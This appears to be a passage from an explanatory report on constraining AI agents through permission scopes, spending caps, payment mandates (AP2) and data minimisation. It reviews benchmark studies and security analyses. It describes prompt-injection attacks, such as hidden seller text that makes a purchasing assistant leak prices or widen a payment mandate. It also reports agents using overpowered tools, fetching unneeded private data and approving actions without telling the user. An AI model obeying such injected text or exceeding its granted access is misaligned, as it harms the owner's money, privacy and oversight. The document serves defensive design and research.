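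A small extension used six tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, office and travel jobs for testing injection attacks. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with a broad token and in none of 24 with a scoped token. But the model, the smallest of the five, completed the user's task in only five of the broad-token runs and six of the scoped-token runs, too few for a good test of whether security interferes with an agent's work. It also never reached the injected text in more than a quarter of the runs.

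### Leaving the choice to the agent

Some models often use more power than a job needs, so an owner may not be able to rely on the assistant's restraint instead of writing scopes. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had modest permissions, and three had more than the task required, such as administrator rights. Six of the models used an overpowered tool in more than 30% of tasks while a modest one was still available. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 65%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

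The problem got worse when the researchers made the modest tools fail temporarily, for instance with a lost connection. GPT-5.2 went straight to an overpowered tool in only 5 tasks, but it turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. The purchasing assistant might similarly respond to a timeout in the "Quotes" folder by searching the whole mailbox.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of overpowered tools. It made one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, far less willing to carry out harmful tasks, but the model's use of these tools rose from 50% to 61%. Telling models to prefer less powerful tools worked better, though less well after errors. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer them lowered its use of overpowered tools to 27%. Newer models may well do better, but the owner doesn't have to depend on that, because hiding a tool the job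 doesn't require keeps both the agent and an attacker from using it.

### Scopes written by people

The owner is the obvious person to write an assistant's permissions, because nobody knows better what the assistant is for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks even though the assistant had not been hijacked.

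One group approved or refused every action. Another approved or refused only ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven excessive ones. The third group wrote four rules beforehand, on spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

The rule-writers blocked the fewest excessive actions, 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group with the flagging model. The difference from the flagging group could be chance, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. Their protection was weak because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask" rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. Participants then approved two thirds of the excessive actions put to them. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions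 they covered.

Experts can write much tighter rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that restricts both the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may give them. Hand-written rules reduced the success rate of attacks on one benchmark to zero. But according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), writing these rules by hand remains error-prone even with Progent's checking tools. In any case, few owners would write rules by hand for every order of paper.

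### Scopes written by software

Progent can also use a language model to write the rules, starting from the owner's request. For the paper order, the first set might permit only reading this week's quotes. As the assistant gets more information, the model proposes changes, such as permission to email the cheapest seller. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones didn't. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once. An injected instruction might mislead the model that writes the rules, but it can't widen the assistant's permissions unless the approver agrees.

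In PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, the services check the agent's calls themselves. Each service receives the owner's request and uses a language model to translate it into a formula for the exact call it should receive. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, Chase should receive a call for one payment to Citi, equal to the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it on the way to Chase. If the balance is $400, a payment of $100 goes through. A payment of $101, or of $100 to somebody else, triggers a question to the user.

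*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes a simpler method, which predicts permissions from the task description. Before the agent starts, a small language model reads the description and predicts which of 15 permissions the job needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The agent gets those permissions only if its department may hold them. This method can't restrict the arguments the agent passes when it uses a permission. But the model isn't given anything the agent reads later, so malicious instructions in an email can influence the prediction only if they get into the task description.

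| Who writes the scope | Harmful or excessive actions | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, with four general rules (Yan) | 60% of excessive actions went ahead | Nearly all necessary actions went ahead |
| A researcher, by hand (Hagverdiyev) | 0 of 2,054 requests outside the task went ahead | 0 of 2,463 requests within the task refused |
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | On AgentDojo, 1.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 39.9% without Progent; on ASB, another benchmark, 3.9% compared with 70.3% | Agents completed about as many tasks as before |
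| PAuth (Sharma and colleagues) | 0 of 634 rogue calls went ahead without a question to the user | 29 of 100 tasks needed the user's approval as originally worded, and none after rewriting |
| Prediction from the task (Noyan) | No attacks tested; 84% of permissions removed, weighted by risk | 23 of 100 tasks lacked a permission they needed |

The tests are too different for a ranking, but each row has a weakness that matters to an owner.

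Progent's results are the most impressive, because in the main tests Shi and colleagues simulated a careless owner who approved every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion instead, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. The agents in that benchmark could use non-sensitive read-only tools freely, so the result is stronger evidence of control over what an agent does than over what it reads. On ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. In a team of one coordinator and six sub-agents, a single shared set of Progent rules stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

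Progent adds protection even when the model already resists injection. Attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues credit the low rate without Progent to the model's own safety mechanisms, which make the agent less likely to follow an injected instruction. Progent limits what the agent can do if it follows one anyway.

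PAuth's perfect score on legitimate tasks depended on the tasks being carefully worded. One original task was to invite a new colleague to a chat service and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in somebody else's message. The rewritten version gave her name, her email address and the two channels, but real owners tend to write like the original. PAuth also needs every service, or a trusted proxy in front of it, to run a language model that translates requests correctly. Four models did so on every task they were given, but Sharma and colleagues describe the tasks as favourable.

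Department limits alone achieved 28%, so Noyan's 84% suggests that setting permissions for each task removes far more than setting them for each role. But the figure includes permissions removed by mistake, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable predictor must leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission and reach 90% precision, meaning roughly that nine in ten permissions it grants are needed. No version met both conditions. With its standard settings, the small model left 21% of tasks short and gave 23% more than they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11% short but gave 42% too much.

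Noyan also tried banning dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. When the bans covered everything a department may do, they blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three of the six departments. Nearly all of the blocked tasks used only one of the two permissions, so it would probably be better to block an agent only when it tries to use the second.

### What approval prompts cost

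All three automatic systems can fall back on asking the owner. If the purchasing assistant does 20 jobs a day and they resemble the test tasks, PAuth would interrupt about six of them, and Noyan's predictor would leave four or five without a permission they need. Asking about every call would mean at least 37 prompts a day, since 44 of PAuth's 100 test tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

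Commercial agents mostly offer users either many prompts or little control. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five of them in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval for every action that required permission, and they found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but the software sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems proposed by researchers. None fully combined little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

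Many users respond to approval prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the software was approving actions automatically, often because users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

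*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more than others, so warning people about the danger may not help much. The sample wasn't representative, and people may underreport their own carelessness.

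*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates for GitHub Copilot's code rose by 9.1 percentage points as reviewers gained experience. People who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts. This suggests that the reviewers changed, though all three agents could have improved at the same time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference and stop asking for approval.

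Fatigue isn't the whole explanation. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on all 18 actions spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of the excessive ones. Eighteen prompts are unlikely to tire anyone, and the rule-writers saw only 11 on average and approved more. Many of the excessive actions probably looked helpful. When 31 rule-writers were asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm a flight, all of them agreed, although nobody had requested the call. An attacker who wants an approval will try to make the action look equally helpful.

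Progent has the advantage of rarely asking for approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of its rule changes widened the agent's permissions and needed approval. An owner who sees so few prompts may read them.

### Abuse inside the scope

Suppose the owner sets the permissions correctly, so the assistant may read this week's quotes and email only the sellers who sent them, with no attachments. The dishonest seller then changes the hidden text to an instruction to reply with the lowest price anyone else has offered. The assistant follows it and reveals the rival's price. The request passes at every level in the first table because the assistant is allowed to email this seller.

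The seller might not need an email. It could write in the hidden text that the other suppliers have run out of paper, and the assistant would then order from the wrong one without making a forbidden request. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't address attacks that change only what an agent writes and never trigger a dangerous tool call. A rule can fix who receives an email, but not its wording if the owner wants the assistant to write it.

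An agent can also make an honest mistake without exceeding its scope. In one of Hagverdiyev's early trials, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. The scope permitted both payments because it listed actions and resources but didn't record how often the agent had used them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between what an agent is allowed to do and what its user intended, which in this case was one payment.

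A service that keeps count could refuse the second payment. Counting doesn't help with the leaked price, because the seller needs only one email.

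## How can an agent's spending be capped?

Spending is easier to limit than the wording of an email, because a bank or a wallet can count money. But a cap works only if a system outside the agent enforces it. Writing "never spend more than $200" in the purchasing assistant's instructions isn't enough, because an injected instruction may override that line, and a thief who has copied the card details can spend without going through the model.

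### Kinds of cap

| Kind of cap | Example for the purchasing assistant | What enforces it | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | At most $200 at a time | Whoever approves the payment, such as the card's issuer | Make many purchases of $199 |
| Per period | $50 a day | A payment service with a running total that restarts daily | Come back tomorrow |
| Total | $1,000 for the whole job | A payment service with a running total that never restarts | Take it all at once |
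| Per merchant | $100 a month at each seller | A payment service with a separate total for each seller | Spread purchases over many sellers |
| Prepaid balance | A wallet holding $100 | The wallet, which has no more to pay out | Empty it, and empty it again after each top-up |

Most owners need more than one of these caps. Dakota, a payments company, lets an owner give an agent a list of payees with a separate budget for each. According to its documentation, each new payee adds a budget, so the agent's total allowance can grow even if nobody raises an existing budget. At $100 per payee, going from three payees to twenty raises the total from $300 to $2,000. Dakota therefore allows a new payee only if the rule also sets an overall limit on the amount or number of payments.

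A prepaid balance is the simplest cap. It works even if the agent's spending rules are missing or wrong, but automatic top-ups defeat it. The cap matters most for cryptocurrency wallets, because cryptocurrency transfers usually can't be reversed, whereas a bank can often reverse a card payment.

Several payment protocols for agents build limits into the credential. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes four of them. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, the agent gets a payment token that expires and works only for a given amount, currency, merchant and checkout session. With x402, which agents use to pay for online services, the wallet signs a separate authorisation for each payment request.

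### Alerts and hard stops

A budget alert tells the owner that spending has passed some figure. A hard stop refuses the payment that would pass it. *APEX* (2026), which describes a payment system for agents, has a typical rule. If *S* is what the agent has spent today, *c* the cost of the new request and *B* the daily budget, the system accepts the request only if

*S* + *c* ≤ *B*

It makes this check before any money moves. An alert comes afterwards, and if it arrives at night, the spending may continue until morning.

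Agents can overspend without any attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases, from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects, of agents running up unexpected bills, mostly for language model use. In the worst case, a user reported losing about $2,150. The paper also lists 47 related entries, such as requests for budget features that didn't exist. Across all 110 entries, the most common mechanism was a retry loop, in which an agent keeps repeating a failed step and pays for each attempt. Because Khan searched for failures, the catalogue can't show how often agents overspend, but it shows that many frameworks lacked a reliable way to stop spending.

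A basic hard stop isn't difficult to build. In Khan's tests with a single agent, a four-line counter that checked each call's estimated cost in advance stayed within the limit in all 30 runs. Estimating the cost is harder, because nobody knows exactly what a call to a language model will cost until the model has finished its answer. The counter has to set aside enough for an expensive answer and return what the call doesn't use. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost, so an agent near its limit may have to stop with money left. Even this reserve can be too little for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for the hidden reasoning and the usual limit on the answer's length doesn't cover it.

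### A purchase under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to fit the spending cap to each job. Google announced it in September 2025, released version 0.2 in April 2026 and has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", so it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. AP2 aims to keep the worst financial outcome within fixed bounds even when the agent has been fooled.

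AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company may play several of them:

- the shopping agent, here the purchasing assistant;
- the merchant;
- the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment and is therefore an issuer;
- the merchant's payment processor;
- the trusted surface, a screen where the owner reads and approves what the agent proposes.

No language model may run the trusted surface. Ordinary code must also do all the checking, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else.

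The owner approves purchases through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and on what terms. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. According to the documentation of UCP, a commerce protocol that works with AP2, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

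| Mandate | Open form | Closed form | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Conditions on what the agent may buy | One cart, as signed by the merchant | The merchant |
| Payment | Limits on amount, payee, means of payment and dates | One exact amount to one payee | The credential provider, the merchant's processor and sometimes the card network |

Suppose the owner wants the assistant to buy paper while the owner is away. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

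1. **Drafting.** The assistant turns the request into an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. **Approval.** The trusted surface displays both. The owner confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. It also writes the assistant's public key into them, so that nobody else can use them. The owner then leaves.
3. **Shopping.** The assistant fills a cart. The merchant signs a record of the checkout, with the goods and the price.
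4. **Closing.** The assistant writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and signs them with its private key. Both contain the same hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
5. **Release of the money.** The credential provider checks the signatures, compares the closed payment mandate with the limits in the open one, and returns a payment token.
6. **Completion.** The merchant compares the checkout mandates with the cart. The processor checks that the payment token belongs to this checkout, and each of them issues a signed receipt.

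If the owner is present, there is no need for open mandates. The owner sees the finished cart and approves the closed mandates directly.

The hash ties the payment to one purchase. If a thief steals the closed payment mandate and tries to buy a television with it, the check fails because the television's checkout has a different hash. A thief can't use a stolen open mandate without the assistant's private key, as with the sender-constrained tokens described earlier.

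AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a sample mandate that limits the agent to $200 and one merchant, and expires after one hour. The agent closes it 13 seconds after it is created, with a $199 purchase. An owner can also set a total budget and limit how often the agent may reuse the mandate, for example monthly and at most twelve times.

A hijacked assistant can usually renew an ordinary token by itself, but it can't sign a new open mandate. When the hour is up, an attacker has to get the owner to approve another one. A short lifetime is therefore more useful for an open mandate than for the assistant's calendar token.

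### What security tests of AP2 found

The weak point is the moment when the limits go into the mandate. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight of them high. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own and attacked it. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50, and a dishonest merchant obtains a valid mandate for $80 in three steps:

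1. One part of the shopping agent is supposed to compare each mandate with the user's request. A software update has loosened its instructions, so it now accepts deviations that seem justified.
2. The merchant's catalogue says that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent copies the range into the mandate and leaves out the restriction on payees.

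The trusted surface presents the $80 ceiling and the missing restriction as extra leeway, and the user approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera. Every signature is valid, and AP2 correctly enforces a limit the user never wanted.

Aviv and colleagues note that the attack fails if any of its three steps fails. They propose that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, clearly indicate when any payee is allowed, and reject a maximum above what the user asked for. The last measure seems the most dependable, because people in Yan's experiment readily approved actions that looked helpful. It requires the user to have stated the limit somewhere the agent can't rewrite it.

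Aviv and colleagues also found a problem with the fraud checks used alongside caps. According to AP2's documentation, the trusted surface collects the risk information attached to a payment, but in the sample code the shopping agent can write it. Someone with a stolen card could run their own agent and have it report a low risk and an identity check that never took place.

Jiang and colleagues looked for flaws with a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of steps that break a stated rule. They reported 40 new findings, ten of them in AP2. These are inconsistencies in specifications and sample code, and the researchers don't claim to have broken any live payment system. Two of them weaken the limits described above:

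- **The list of permitted merchants.** AP2's code compares merchants by their identification numbers, but if either number is missing it compares names and websites instead. A different merchant with the same name and website then passes. AP2 requires the number, yet the example of a merchant list in its own documentation leaves it out.
- **The tie to one purchase.** A company that uses AP2's code to check a payment mandate can forget to supply the hash of the final checkout. The code then accepts a mandate that belongs to a different checkout. If the company supplies the hash, the code catches the mismatch.

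AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a purchase as a whole number of cents, and the sample mandate accordingly writes $200 as 20000, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. If one program read a cap in cents and another read it in dollars, their limits would differ by a factor of 100.

### Many small thefts

A daily cap limits how fast money leaves, so the loss depends on how long the compromise lasts. If the cap is *c* dollars a day and the owner takes *d* days to notice, a thief can take up to

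*c* × *d*

If an agent's spending is capped at $50 a day and an attack takes 14 days to discover, the attacker can spend at most $700. If 1,000 agents share the same flaw and the attacker exploits all of them, the total can reach $700,000.

| Days to discovery | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50,000 |
| 14 | $700 | $700,000 |
| 30 | $1,500 | $1,500,000 |

The maximum is slightly higher, at $750, if the count restarts at midnight, because 14 full days starting at noon fall on 15 calendar days.

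Alerts can reduce *d* while the hard stop limits *c*. But an alert set to go off near the cap may never do so if the thief takes $20 a day in purchases that look like office supplies. The owner is more likely to notice the theft by comparing receipts with deliveries. Even if nobody notices, a total cap of $200 on the whole job limits the loss to that amount.

The $700,000 loss may fall on one company with 1,000 agents or on 1,000 owners who lose $700 each. In the second case, each owner may consider the cap a success even though the attacker collects the full $700,000, which can cover the cost of an attack that a single $700 theft wouldn't. No individual owner can cap that total, but a payment company that serves all of them could if it noticed that many agents had started paying the same new seller.

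A company can put all its agents under a shared cap. If its 1,000 agents normally spend a total of $3,000 a day, a shared limit of $5,000 a day reduces the most they could spend in 14 days from $700,000 to $70,000. But a few hijacked agents could use up the day's budget early and leave the others unable to buy anything.

A cap also has to allow the largest legitimate purchase. The assistant might spend $30 on most days and $400 on the day it books the train to the trade fair. A daily cap high enough for the train would let a thief take $400 every day. A separate mandate for the train avoids this by setting its own amount, payee and expiry, but the owner has to approve it.

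### Requests that outrun the counter

Suppose the assistant has a budget of $50 and has spent nothing. Two of its sub-agents each try to make a $40 purchase at the same moment. The payment service looks up the total spent, finds zero and approves the first request. If it looks up the total for the second request before recording the first purchase, it finds zero again and approves that request too, bringing the assistant's spending to $80.

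*n* simultaneous requests can spend up to *n* times the remaining budget. Under a $50 daily cap, twenty requests for $50 each could spend $1,000, twenty days' allowance, in a few seconds. An attacker who controls the agent can deliberately send them together.

Khan tested accidental overspending by having several sub-agents draw on one budget. They exceeded it in all 30 runs without protection, but in none of 30 runs with a lock that let only one sub-agent at a time check the total and update it. Eleven entries in Khan's catalogue involve costs that multiplied as agents delegated work.

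The remedy is to set the money aside in the same step as the check. If *R* is the amount already promised to payments in progress, the rule becomes

*S* + *R* + *c* ≤ *B*

and the service adds *c* to *R* before it looks at the next request. Dakota does something similar with scheduled payments, counting them against the budget for the period when they fall due. *APEX* adds up only payments that have already gone through, so it would need some other way to keep simultaneous requests apart.

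AP2 leaves part of this problem to its users. If an open mandate includes a budget, the companies that check it have to keep a running total. The sample mandate has no budget, only a $200 ceiling per purchase, so a hijacked agent could try to close it five times within the hour, for $995 in all. Under AP2, the shopping agent is not supposed to sign overlapping mandates, but rejecting them is optional ("MAY") for the credential provider, card network or processor. This relies on the agent, which is odd in a protocol that treats it as a potential attacker. An owner would be safer with a credential provider that always rejects the second mandate. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), which studied the reuse of AP2 mandates, concluded that a checker needs both to enforce single use and to tie each mandate to its context, because each measure stops failures that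 the other misses.

Honest retries can also cause double payments. Jiang and colleagues reproduced one in the Machine Payments Protocol, another protocol for paying online services. After the service accepted a payment but failed to deliver, a client that started again paid twice, while a client that asked for delivery with its original proof of payment paid once. A unique number on each order might also have prevented the double payment in Hagverdiyev's trial.

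### Fraudulent sellers

An attacker can profit without exceeding a spending cap by tricking the agent into buying from the wrong seller. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) attacked a shopping agent built on AP2 with injected text. Aviv and colleagues describe this as a test of version 0.1 and report that the attacks changed how the agent ranked products and leaked user data, even though the mandates were properly signed. A seller who reaches the top of the ranking this way can charge $199 for a worthless product under a $200 cap.

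A list of permitted merchants is the best defence among the caps, because it keeps out sellers the owner has never heard of. But it also prevents the assistant from finding cheaper sellers, which is part of its job. An owner could compromise by allowing purchases of up to $200 from known sellers and up to $30 from new ones.

None of these limits guarantees the quality of the goods. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 12 systems and standards for transactions between agents prevent payment for work that doesn't meet the agreed terms. Seven did so under restrictive conditions, and five, including AP2 and x402, did not. AP2 wasn't designed to do this, though its mandates and receipts give both sides evidence for a dispute. That evidence may help a dishonest seller show that the owner approved the purchase, but it doesn't prove that the goods arrived.

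### Stolen model-access keys

Many agents also hold a key to a language model service. Such a key is a form of payment authority, because the provider bills the owner for every call made with it. In hrbrmstr's experiment, the thief first tried to run a model at the owner's expense.

A counter inside the owner's software does nothing against this theft, because the thief sends calls directly to the provider. Khan, whose own tool is a counter of that kind, acknowledges that callers outside the program can always bypass it. The cap has to be somewhere the thief can't avoid:

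- **At the provider.** Khan recommends Amazon's model service, Bedrock, for owners who want it to cut off access automatically when spending passes a threshold. It can't enforce one budget across several providers. A limit on the length of each answer doesn't replace it, because the thief can make any number of calls.
- **In a prepaid account.** The loss stops at the balance, provided that automatic top-up is off.
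- **In a proxy.** A program between the agent and the provider can keep the real key, like the vault described earlier, and also cap the calls that pass through it. An attacker who takes over the agent is then subject to that cap.

All three leave the owner with a smaller problem, which is that the agent stops working once the thief has used up the budget they share.

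## How much data does an agent need to hold?

Counting the messages an assistant reads doesn't measure potential loss as well as counting the dollars that leave an account, because one message with a scanned passport may be worth more to a thief than ten thousand others. A thief who copies the mailbox also keeps the copy after every access token expires, so the owner can limit the loss only in advance, by keeping data away from the assistant or removing it when the job is done.

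### Four ways to hold less

| Measure | On the purchasing assistant | What a thief who controls the assistant can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | For the paper order, a program passes on only the seller, price and delivery date from each quote | This week's prices |
| Stand-in values | The assistant sees "PASSPORT_1", and a separate service puts the real number into the train booking | Whatever the service agrees to convert |
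| Answers instead of records | The calendar replies "free" or "busy" for a given day and never shows an entry | An outline of the calendar, one question at a time |
| Deletion | When the paper arrives, the owner's software deletes the quotes, notes and logs and keeps the receipt | Data from jobs in progress |

Stand-in values work like the credential vault described earlier. *DP-MemView* (2026) mentions a system called MemPrivacy that uses them for an assistant's memory. MemPrivacy replaces each private value with a placeholder that shows its type, sends the text to a model in the cloud, and restores the real values on the owner's side. For the train booking, the model only has to put the passport placeholder in the right box. A thief who steals the placeholder doesn't get the passport number, but a hijacked assistant could put "PASSPORT_1" in an email to the attacker, so the service that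 restores the real values has to check where each one is going first.

Answers also reveal information. With about 65 questions, one for each working day in a three-month period, a thief could learn when the owner is busy, though not where or with whom. The calendar could limit each job to a few questions.

Researchers test these measures by looking at either what an agent takes in or what it sends out. An attacker who compromises the agent can get at everything it has taken in, so tests of intake are more useful for estimating the owner's loss. For example, an assistant can reveal little to every seller it writes to and still hold the owner's whole mailbox.

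### Filtering before the agent sees the data

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) splits an assistant into two models. The first, the minimizer, sees the owner's task and all the owner's data, but nothing from outside, and selects the details the task needs. The second talks to the outside party and receives only those details, so an outsider who fools it can't get the rest of the owner's data from it. If the outside party has a good reason to want more, the assistant asks the owner.

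The researchers invented 20 people with 26 personal details each, and eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table. An outside party asked for one detail at a time, either plainly or with a story to justify the request. In one story, aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age. These are the results for Google's Gemini Ultra on the more clear-cut details and tasks:

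| Assistant | Proper questions answered, plain | Improper questions refused, plain | Proper questions answered, with a story | Improper questions refused, with a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has all the data | 98.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| Has filtered data | 88.7% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |

The filter made the stories nearly useless, but the agent could no longer answer about one proper question in ten. The filter also needed a precise description of the task. When it was given only the general area, such as "health", protection against plain improper questions fell from 97% to 69%, averaged over all eight tasks.

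The personal details in this test came as tidy pairs, such as "dietary restrictions: peanut allergy", but real mailboxes are messier. In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) gave agents long chats and email threads that mixed useful details, such as a couple's plan to buy a television, with private ones, such as their prescriptions. The agents then carried out 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab. Having GPT-4o filter the text first didn't work well. A detailed instruction with a list of sensitive topics and worked examples did better. It reduced the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent leaked something from 36% to 8.5%, while the share it completed fell from 46% to 42%. For an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaks fell from 10% to 6.5% and completed tasks from 35% to 31%.

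All the models failed more than half the tasks. An agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to leak data, so a more capable one might have leaked more. The instruction protects the owner from the agent's own mistakes, but it leaves the private text where the model can read it, so an attacker who takes over the agent can get as much as before.

### What agents fetch when they have a choice

Nobody hands the purchasing assistant a prepared text. It searches the mailbox itself, so much depends on what it looks for. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, tested ten models on 1,182 cases in which a narrow request was enough. An agent that needed two laboratory values, for instance, could ask for those two fields or for the whole patient record, with the national identity number and home address. Nobody attacked the agents. The researchers also tried an instruction to avoid unnecessary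 private data on five of the models:

| Model | Tasks completed | Fetched unneeded private data | The same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% |

Across all ten models, those that completed more tasks tended to fetch more data. But GPT-5.1 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and overreached less than half as often, so completing more tasks doesn't require overreaching more.

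After each task, the researchers asked the agent a question about a sensitive detail. Claude Sonnet 4 had fetched more data than the task needed in 52% of cases, the highest rate of the ten models. It revealed the detail in nearly 90% of those cases. An attacker who can get one message into the conversation may be able to get such details by asking a similar question.

Agents also use private sources when they don't need to. In 55 tasks from *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026), an agent could get the same fact by asking the user, reading a public page or opening a confidential account. To find an airport pickup point, for example, it could check a public flight tracker or log in to a travel account that also contained passport details. Five open-weight models opened the confidential account in 30% of successful runs, and in 45% when the user wasn't available to answer.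 A general instruction to protect privacy lowered the 30% rate by about one percentage point. Labels rating how intrusive each source was lowered it by seven points, and combining the labels with the instruction lowered it by 15.

Halving the problem with a few words is easy, but the owner can do better by choosing tools that don't return the whole record, though many tools can return nothing less. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test environment from 6,675 real agent tools and examined chains that lead from a tool that reads data to one that sends it. In 57% of the chains, the agent sent sensitive data that neither the user's request nor the task called for, and 65% of all the data fields it sent were unnecessary. In one case, a user wanted to email a payment date and amount to an auditor. The file tool returned the full transaction record, and the agent also sent the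 auditor the card number and security code. The researchers wrote prompts to trigger each chain, so their figures show how many chains can leak data, and the rate in everyday use may be higher or lower.

### Trimming what the agent passes on

Whatever the assistant tells a courier or a map service ends up in that company's logs, where the owner can't protect it. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and rewrites each request. It can remove a value, make it more general, replace it with an invented one or shorten it. Suppose a user asks about the weather near their oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer hospital, although "New York, NY" would be enough.

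They score each request by adding up, over the private items in it,

*S* × *E* × *N*

where *S* is the item's sensitivity from 1 to 4, *E* is the risk of exposure to the recipient from 0.2 (the user's own device) to 1 (an outside company with no data agreement), and *N* is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. The hospital's name scores 4, its street address 3 and its postal code 3, for a total of 10. After rewriting, the score is 0.

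Rewriting lowered the total score by 81% to 92% on 307 live requests from three models, and all the requests remained valid for the tools that received them. A valid request may still not give users what they wanted. For example, the owner of a calendar entry renamed "Appointment" may not remember what it was for. The program can remove only what it recognises, and its standard version found 43% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. An optional add-on raised that to 74%. Li and Xu leave prompt injection to other defences, so their program mainly reduces what outside companies hold.

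### Memory and deletion

An assistant that deleted everything after each job would hold little data at any one time. Commercial assistants increasingly keep data between jobs, because remembering the user is a selling point. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all switch memory on by default. *PersistBench* (2026) cites evidence that assistants usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation. If the purchasing assistant works this way, an injected instruction in a paper quote reaches a model that already has the owner's personal profile in its context.

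Jarin and colleagues tested which personal details assistants keep. In June and July 2026, they wrote as two invented people and mentioned 83 kinds of personal detail in ordinary requests, without asking the assistant to remember any of them. They then asked about the details, deleted all memories and chat histories, and asked again.

| Assistant | Details stored | Details visible in the user's memory list | Direct questions that revealed a detail, before deletion | After deletion |
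|---|---|---|---|---|
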